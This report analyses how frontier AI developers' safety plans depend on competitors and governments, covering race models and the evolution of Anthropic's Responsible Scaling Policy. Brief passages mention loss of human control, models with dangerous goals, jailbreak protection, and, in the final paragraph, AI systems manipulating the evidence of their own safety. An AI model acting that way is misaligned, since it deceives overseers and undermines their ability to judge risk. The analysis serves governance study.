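# What AI developers' safety plans assume about competitors and governments

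## Why one developer's safety plan depends on others

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each of these three publishes documents explaining how it will keep the risk of a catastrophe from its AI low. A catastrophe here means something like an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. These documents, which this report calls "safety plans", include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

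A developer can carry out much of its safety plan alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will maintain filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, log all critical AI development work inside the company, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish reports on the risk they pose. The policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take itself in one column and, in another, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second column unilaterally.

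### Four kinds of dependence

A developer's safety plan depends most obviously on its domestic competitors. Any of them can cause a catastrophe no matter how careful the developer is, and a competitor's speed pressures the others to move faster.

The developer's own government matters because it can hold all those rivals to one standard. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide measures would work best if third parties governed every relevant frontier developer and judged whether each one's case for safety was good enough. However, Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that US antitrust law may deter competing labs from cooperating on safety, even where their fear of prosecution is unfounded. For instance, an agreement to pause development can look like an agreement to restrict output. So even rivals who want to coordinate may need their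 government to tell them it is allowed.

A domestic regulator cannot control foreign states or their developers, which may also try to steal models. Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels on the research organisation RAND's scale for its more dangerous capability levels, but adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who remain outside a credible governance regime. How much security a company needs therefore depends partly on diplomacy, which may go badly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would probably shorten the time available for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

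The last group is outside bodies such as evaluators, auditors and standards organisations. Anthropic promises outside review of some of its risk reports, which assumes that competent, impartial reviewers exist and will speak candidly. The developer has more control over this group than over the others, since it decides how much access to give reviewers.

### The collective action problem

In a collective action problem, everyone in a group would be better off if all cooperated, but each member sees an advantage in not cooperating. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, applied the idea to AI companies. A company may prefer that all companies test thoroughly before release, but still release its own product early because it expects competitors to beat it otherwise.

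Askell and her co-authors listed five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large shared benefit from safe development, little harm to a company if another cheats, little gain from cheating, and shared losses when something goes wrong. Their example of little harm from cheating is lead-free solder. Electronics makers had to use it to sell in the European Union, so a competitor who stuck with lead did the others almost no harm. In frontier AI, cheating could do the others great harm, because a catastrophe at one company would hit all of them. The gain from cheating could also be large, if the company that skimps on testing wins the market. The shared losses from a catastrophe do favour cooperation, however. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that if the chance of catastrophe is high enough, each side prefers to hold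 back as long as it can be sure the other will too.

Anthropic now makes a stronger claim than the one from 2019. If one developer paused to put protections in place while others continued, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. A pause can ruin the company that makes it and still lower the danger to everyone else, so evidence that restraint hurts a developer does not show that it makes the world less safe.

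### A worked example

Suppose five developers each carry a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe over some period, and suppose the risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or 95.1%. Total risk, the chance of catastrophe from all developers together, is therefore 4.9%. (Marginal risk is something else again: what a model adds to the danger that other developers' models already create.)

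If one developer pauses and the other four carry on as before, total risk falls to 3.9%. If the pause prompts one of the four to race, and that developer's own risk climbs to 3%, total risk rises to 5.9%, which is higher than before the pause.

Whether total risk is 3.9% or 5.9% depends on how the remaining developers respond to the pause. If one races, its risk has to roughly double, to 2%, before the pause does net harm. If all four respond equally, a rise from 1% to about 1.25% each would cancel the benefit. If the four instead use the pause to slow down and halve their risks, total risk drops to 2.0%. Anthropic's point about lost safety research also applies, because rivals who had been using that research would become more dangerous even without speeding up.

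The 4.9% figure depends on treating developers' failures as independent. Developers use similar methods and might well fail in similar ways. In that case, total risk would start below 4.9%, and one company's exit would reduce it by less than one percentage point.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model to explain why competitors would take more risk because of one another.

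A group of n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so more precautions lower the score. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety when μ is large.

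When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and disaster is then more likely by ε, so it also loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(en), or they stay at full safety if μ is at least en. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so its own safety cuts seldom lead to disaster.

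If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams cut safety most. If everyone knows everything, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e (or at 1, if that is lower), which is just low enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by undercutting it. A close race is then a very dangerous one. Setting μ = 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

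| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams generally mean more danger, but not always when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams gamble and the winner among five is rarely weak. Knowledge of capabilities can also add danger. The risk is never higher when no team knows any capability, even its own, than when each team knows its own or everyone's. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

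The model omits much that matters for safety plans. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in the five-developer example every developer adds risk. The teams also choose only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond.

### What later work confirms and disputes

The result about the number of competitors has held up fairly well. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources towards speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

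Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion from a different set-up, in which each lab keeps its own computing power as others join. In this model, the chance of catastrophe was 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which came from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

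The result about knowledge holds up less well. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, so a lead improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Learning about a rival can then lower or raise the risk, because two states may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are nearly level and drop their precautions. In this model, public knowledge was less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead nearly decides the outcome.

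*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its internal progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before its rival finds out. The paper suggests that evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals find out sooner. The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues seems to be about how teams can use what they know about their rivals. In a race where everybody chooses once, a team can use this knowledge only to decide how hard to push. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it for verification, which means checking whether another party is keeping to an agreement.

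The models disagree about how rivals respond to a pause, the premise that decides the worked example. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. When one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three would cut it to 6%, so the lone lab achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

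In Gan's model, rivals can also speed up when one lab slows down. If the labs are even and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize for winning is more than n(n − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where n is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five, so a little restraint by one lab may well backfire when there are many competitors.

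In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race depends on what they expect of each other. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. When it is high, racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and restraint can be stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader who slows down for a while earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if its rival races regardless, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races at once. If the rival will join in, the same slowdown leads to lasting restraint by both firms.

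There is a little evidence from an experiment with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their own risk of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when behind. That gives some reason to hope that a rival who has just been given the lead will ease off. I would not rely on it heavily, though, because the preregistered hypotheses failed, these patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions of that analysis. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the participant who took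 it, whereas a catastrophe would harm others too.

Overall, this work supports 3.9% more than 5.9%. In its results, rivals more often slow somewhat or carry on as before than speed up. But neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh model the loss of a careful developer's safety research, which is half of Anthropic's argument. A developer that relies on that half needs to argue for it separately.

### Stating the dependence

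A safety plan depends so much on what others do that nobody can judge it without knowing what its developer expects them to do. Each plan should therefore include a statement of dependence, which lists every outside assumption, how likely the developer thinks it is to hold, and what follows if it fails. Anthropic partly does this. It names rivals' conduct as a problem and calls the bad case likely enough to prepare for, but doesn't give a probability.

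The requirement affects two kinds of promise differently. A unilateral commitment applies regardless of what anyone else does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an early example from the first version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. A conditional commitment applies only if others act in a stated way. For example, OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to help it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI first.

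Unilateral commitments need no cooperation, but they are hard to keep, and outsiders may doubt that a company will keep them. Conditional commitments are easier to keep but can achieve less. If each of five developers promises to stop once the other four have stopped, all five can keep their promises without any of them stopping. Someone also has to verify that the condition has been met.

A safety plan can depend on others openly, by stating the assumption where readers will notice it and take it into account, or silently, by needing the assumption to hold without giving readers any reason to notice it. The distinction is not always clear. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, says the policy had always contained language allowing the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but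 acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself in advance. Readers did get that impression. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post considers an earlier description of such commitments, under which developers would delay "if needed", and finds it odd to read into those words an unstated exception for when others are not delaying.

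## How Anthropic moved from a pause commitment to stated dependence on rivals

Since September 2023, Anthropic's policy has contained some version of an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals lack equivalent ones. The clause became broader over time, and in February 2026 the company rebuilt the policy around it.

### METR's advice on escape clauses

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. Under such a policy, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and stops building more capable models if its protections fall behind. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) acknowledged that such policies could backfire if careful developers slowed down while careless ones continued at full speed.

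METR's answer was a narrow exception. A developer could keep scaling (making its models more capable) if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and had tried everything else to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that the danger was immediate and that its own systems contributed to it. It would keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

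These conditions discourage a company from using the exception. A company that tells a government its products could cause a catastrophe can expect trouble from regulators, customers and its own staff, so it has a reason to wait until it has no alternative. The announcement would also warn everyone else.

### The clause in versions 1 and 2

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. More capable models need higher levels. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

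The procedure for updating the policy included an exception under which Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Its example was an imminent global catastrophe, caused by a rogue state's reckless scaling, that AI would help defend against. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met this test. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic also rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it could start a "race to the bottom".

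The second version of the policy had a much broader clause. As worded in version 2.2, from May 2025, it said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself.

| | METR's advice (2023) | Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) |
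|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptably high risk from other developers' scaling | A clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Another developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Reason for relaxing | Careful developers would fall behind careless ones | AI would help defend against the bad actor | The developer's own marginal risk would be small |
| Duties beforehand | Try everything else, including lobbying for regulation | Consult governments | Only the usual board approval for a policy change |
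| Duties when relaxing | Tell staff, board and authorities that scaling is no longer safe | Make the case public as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards before lobbying, whereas METR wanted the lobbying to come first. The justification also changed from defence to marginal risk, meaning the risk a developer adds to what its rivals already create. Whether that added risk is small depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one, but each developer adds its own chance of losing control of its AI.

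The earlier example of five developers, each with an independent 1% risk, shows the difference. If one of them lets its risk rise to 2%, total risk goes up by 0.96 percentage points. If a reckless rival carries a 20% risk, the same lapse still adds 0.78 points. So when the failures are independent, a rival's recklessness does little to excuse a developer's own. Anthropic's clause covered both kinds of danger without distinguishing them.

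### What version 3.0 changed

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that under the original policy it had meant to use each capability threshold to show its evidence to governments and other developers and persuade them to act too. Some safeguards at the higher thresholds would be too hard for one company, but Anthropic hoped that by the time models reached those thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

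Some of the plan worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require frameworks of this kind. But the evidence on whether models had reached the thresholds was ambiguous, the political climate turned against regulation, and Anthropic came to think the higher safeguards might be impossible to implement without collective action. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

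In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause and introduced the separate columns for company plans and industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations involving competitors, such as when it has a clear lead.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes Anthropic's move as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Now it commits to weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if others do or if it is clearly ahead. Both policies could lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic previously had to change its own rules before going ahead without the stronger ones, and now it only has to explain its decision.

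It does so in two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to get better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them through its bug bounty programme. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections are in place. They cover all its publicly released models and some used only internally. Each report must also explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks.

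Anthropic has extra duties if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but defends going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. It must then report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits there are in continuing
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy changes, must both approve the report.

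This procedure is more demanding than the one in version 2.2, but it still falls short of METR's advice because Anthropic does not have to exhaust other options first or notify state authorities that its scaling is unsafe. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out another gap. The report must weigh risks against benefits, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits and still release the model.

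Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic kept the two columns and the collective action argument for them.

### Which safeguards became recommendations

The change matters most for preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The table compares what Anthropic required of itself in version 2.2 with the two columns of version 3.0.

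| Capability | Required in version 2.2 | Company plan in version 3.0 | Industry recommendation in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make more destructive weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | ASL-3 safeguards for more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers on early detection | Protection against well-resourced attackers, with security near RAND's fourth level |
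| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states | Experimental security projects, fuller logs and systematic tests of how its models behave | Security near RAND's fourth level, and a strong argument that models lack dangerous goals |

In the last row, version 2.2 required Anthropic to have security that would stop states from stealing the weights, while version 3.0 commits it to funding and completing research projects that look for ways to achieve such security. Anthropic can continue even if those projects fail.

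Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk from models with misaligned goals. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to explaining this, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same information.

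GovAI also notes, in Anthropic's favour, that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in use and had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it dropped. The loss is therefore in future protection, and nobody can say exactly how much those standards would have provided.

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", but nine months later it said that some of them might be impossible without collective action. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had begun pushing for it in February 2025, three months before version 2.2 came out. Version 2.2 did not mention that he already doubted the approach.

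This kind of silence can mislead people making their own plans. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, who reports an amateur background in computer security, recalls talking with people who thought it was vital to beat China to powerful AI. When the commenter objected that China would just steal the weights, these people replied that Anthropic had committed to prevent that.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

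Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he defends the new version, speaking for himself and not the company. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies, which were meant to make companies build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create more agreement about the risks. In his view, none of these goals needs an unbreakable promise.

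Karnofsky's main example of the policy succeeding is protection against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The policy set a hard but achievable target of strong protection against jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Meeting it took work from many parts of the company, where people were busy with other priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, some of them would probably have made this work a priority and others would not, and the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right.

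#### Unreachable targets

Staff generally understood the old policy's next targets to require protection against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or giving up most of the company's ability to deploy its models. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running a 5K, where aiming for a personal record makes you faster than aiming for a world record.

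He also argues that such targets distort risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

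One commenter replied that if this pressure exists, it should make people doubt whether Anthropic can govern itself at all. The commenter argued that removing the consequences of an honest answer makes honesty easier but leaves the company free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, like the pressure not to admit a mistake, and said it did not imply a governance failure.

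His answer explains where the pressure came from, but it does not show that Anthropic should make the assessment itself. Under either policy, a company with a profitable model to release has a reason to play down its dangers, and outside assessors would help. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers models above a very high capability threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic says it is trying out such reviews before it has to.

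#### The grey zone

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk from its models is low, but cannot make a convincing case that the risk is high either.

Anthropic has already had difficulty determining whether its models pose a high risk of helping people make biological weapons. It introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not show that the risk was low enough without them. More than nine months later, after efforts that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. According to Anthropic, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests no longer provide reassurance that the risk is low. Slower laboratory studies might resolve the uncertainty, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

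METR's escape clause depended on a developer knowing when its work had become dangerous and being able to announce it. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that comes early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. A careful company may start to worry long before it can persuade anyone else.

He expects that a unilateral pause in the grey zone would look like a false alarm. Anthropic would seem "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that falls behind loses some influence over policy.

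Karnofsky doesn't rule out a pause. He has a private document about the circumstances that would call for one, and says he may publish a version of it. But he has very little confidence that he could define those circumstances well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that METR's announcement would work as intended, but a weaker reason to proceed, because if nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, its developer cannot either. The commenter who raised the question of self-government also made this point, and thought Anthropic was responding to a more dangerous situation by becoming more reckless. Karnofsky agreed that the political situation had worsened, but thought the technical picture had improved somewhat, and denied that stricter commitments are necessarily less reckless.

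Karnofsky's prediction about how people would react to a pause is also uncertain. GovAI, by contrast, expects that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have led others to act. Neither side offers a precedent. Karnofsky's prediction is about the politics of early 2026, and he accepts that under other conditions a pause could be the best way to warn people of the danger.

#### Two explanations for one change

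Anthropic attributes the change in its policy to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky attributes it first of all to design flaws in the old policy and does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He says people at Anthropic had different ideas of what the original policy was for, and that he believes both accounts are honest.

The difference affects what would bring the pause commitment back. Strong safeguards at every other developer would solve a collective action problem, but they would not help if the problem is that rigid targets distort a company's judgement.

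### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say Anthropic presented the old policy as binding, and there is good evidence for this. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally". It called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part and did not mention the emergency exception. Even in version 2.2, the summary opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, while the escape clause was in a footnote on page 13.

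One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. The commenter quoted an exchange with one of those employees, Evan Hubinger. Hubinger replied that in that exchange he had been answering a claim that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He wrote that the text did make this clear, and that whether Anthropic might change the text was a separate question.

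The commenter answered with an analogy. Suppose a website tells a worried user that its privacy policy forbids it to share private messages. If it changed the policy a week later, shared the messages, and explained that it had only been describing the policy at the time, most users would feel deceived.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable. But he also asked who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it, since he had seen few specific examples. When asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, he replied that this revision had taken a year of effort. Another commenter objected that this shows only that the commitments were inconvenient to change.

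The complaint is stronger about version 1.0 than about version 2.2. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy, but in 2023 it told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, and the emergency exception did not cover ordinary competitors. Someone who joined Anthropic then because of the pause commitment had no particular reason to think that commercial rivals could lead the company to drop it. A careful reader of version 2.2 could have known this, although Anthropic did little to make it clear to other readers.

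Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for giving up hard commitments but credits it for saying so. He argues that breaking commitments officially now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later, especially just before a release.

### Whether the commitment could have restrained rivals

Another objection is that the commitment was supposed to prevent a race, so Anthropic can't justify dropping it by saying that pausing looks unattractive during one. The commenter who raised it compared the commitment to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating does no good once the missiles have landed, but the certainty of retaliation may prevent the attack.

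The analogy is flawed because a promise to pause doesn't threaten Anthropic's rivals. Retaliation hurts the country that attacked, whereas a pause by Anthropic would leave its rivals with one fewer competitor.

A credible promise to pause could still give rivals a reason to ease off, if they would prefer to go slowly and are racing mainly because they fear Anthropic. The models described earlier offer some support for this, since in them a firm that credibly slows down often leads others to slow somewhat. Karnofsky thinks the real companies are different, and that some of those not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. Much of the disagreement depends on this claim, which is hard to check because he declines to name the companies.

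### Imitation and regulation

GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many modelled on Anthropic's own. It worries that these companies will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises the outsiders' question of why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

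Karnofsky hopes others will copy the policy. He does not believe any frontier developer would pause for long because of a document like this, so he sees little harm in saying so. He expects the pressure to come from outsiders who compare the companies' reports. One commenter doubted that Anthropic could persuade the industry to follow recommendations it does not follow itself, and compared this to a non-vegan preaching veganism.

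Governments could also conclude that companies' safety recommendations are empty talk, or that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. Karnofsky considers both conclusions mostly true, and sees conveying the truth as an advantage of the new policy.

If the second conclusion is right, Anthropic ought to be working hard for regulation. GovAI thinks the company is doing less than its own argument implies it should, although GovAI recognises that the politics are difficult. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a defender of Anthropic listed what the company already does, including supporting regulation, funding political groups that favour it, trialling outside audits, and opposing a moratorium on state AI laws.

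A critic replied that, apart from the last item, these steps mostly produce information or leave the final decision to the company, and would never force it to delay a model. That description of the list seems largely fair. The steps could still be useful, because a government that wanted to impose a delay would first need information and auditors. But they fall well short of the condition METR attached to using an escape clause, which was an intensive campaign for rules that would stop every developer, including Anthropic. Anthropic never had to show that it had met this condition, because it rewrote its policy instead of invoking the clause.

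### GovAI's three options

The authors of GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, think that Anthropic had three options:

1. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it. It would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came. It would then have an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it was not.
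3. It could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures.

Williams and Freund prefer the third, although they first reacted rather negatively to the new policy. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

But their objection to the second option also applies to the third. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, so it has the same incentive to underestimate that risk. The new policy adds a published analysis and approval by the board and the trust, but Anthropic could have added both to the old escape clause.

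Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy and holding the new one in reserve until Anthropic needed the clause, and says this would not obviously have been wrong. He had two main reasons against it. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make the risk very low. And if Anthropic used the clause in the grey zone and nobody was alarmed, other developers would learn that they could scrap their own commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

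Those are reasonable arguments for separating achievable plans from ideal ones, but they do less to explain why Anthropic's unconditional promises are so modest. GovAI believes that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk will attract less scrutiny than a broken promise to pause. It suggests that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap goals, and require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Both would be relatively small burdens whatever competitors did, so the collective action problem is a weak reason to leave them out.

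## Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors, scenario by scenario

A one-page appendix to Anthropic's policy lists what the company promises to do if its competitors are far behind, careful, or ahead of it on a particular safeguard. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

### The three commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up. The third, "general upleveling", covers safeguards for models of any kind.

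| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Promised action | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about competitors | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
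| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays as needed | Anthropic matches them, as far as it can tell |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about one competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything | None stated |

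The first commitment is easier to end than to trigger. It takes effect only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or "soon".

Delaying also uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, its rivals advance at Anthropic's normal pace, and a lead of less than two months is no longer significant. If Anthropic stops completely, it has four months to produce its safety argument. If it continues at half speed, it has eight. If the argument takes a year, the duty to delay ends before the argument is finished in either case. Ending the duty then makes sense for a company that thinks losing its lead would make the world less safe, but it means the commitment only gives Anthropic time for the safety work and does not ensure that the work is finished.

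In the second scenario, one careless competitor is enough to remove the duty. If four competitors are close to having highly capable models, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is 41%. Even if they all can, the duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about each of them. If every developer adopted this clause, they could all wait for one another. Anthropic says it intends to invest in safety and show this publicly regardless, which would help, but this is not one of the three commitments.

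General upleveling is the only commitment that one careful rival can trigger alone. Even an expensive safeguard can qualify, as long as it would cost Anthropic about as much as it cost the rival.

### Four situations

If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it has to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry. Under that standard, a developer needs strong security against theft and a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get much help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this argument would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. The developer also has to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, accounting for the possibility that AI systems manipulated the evidence.

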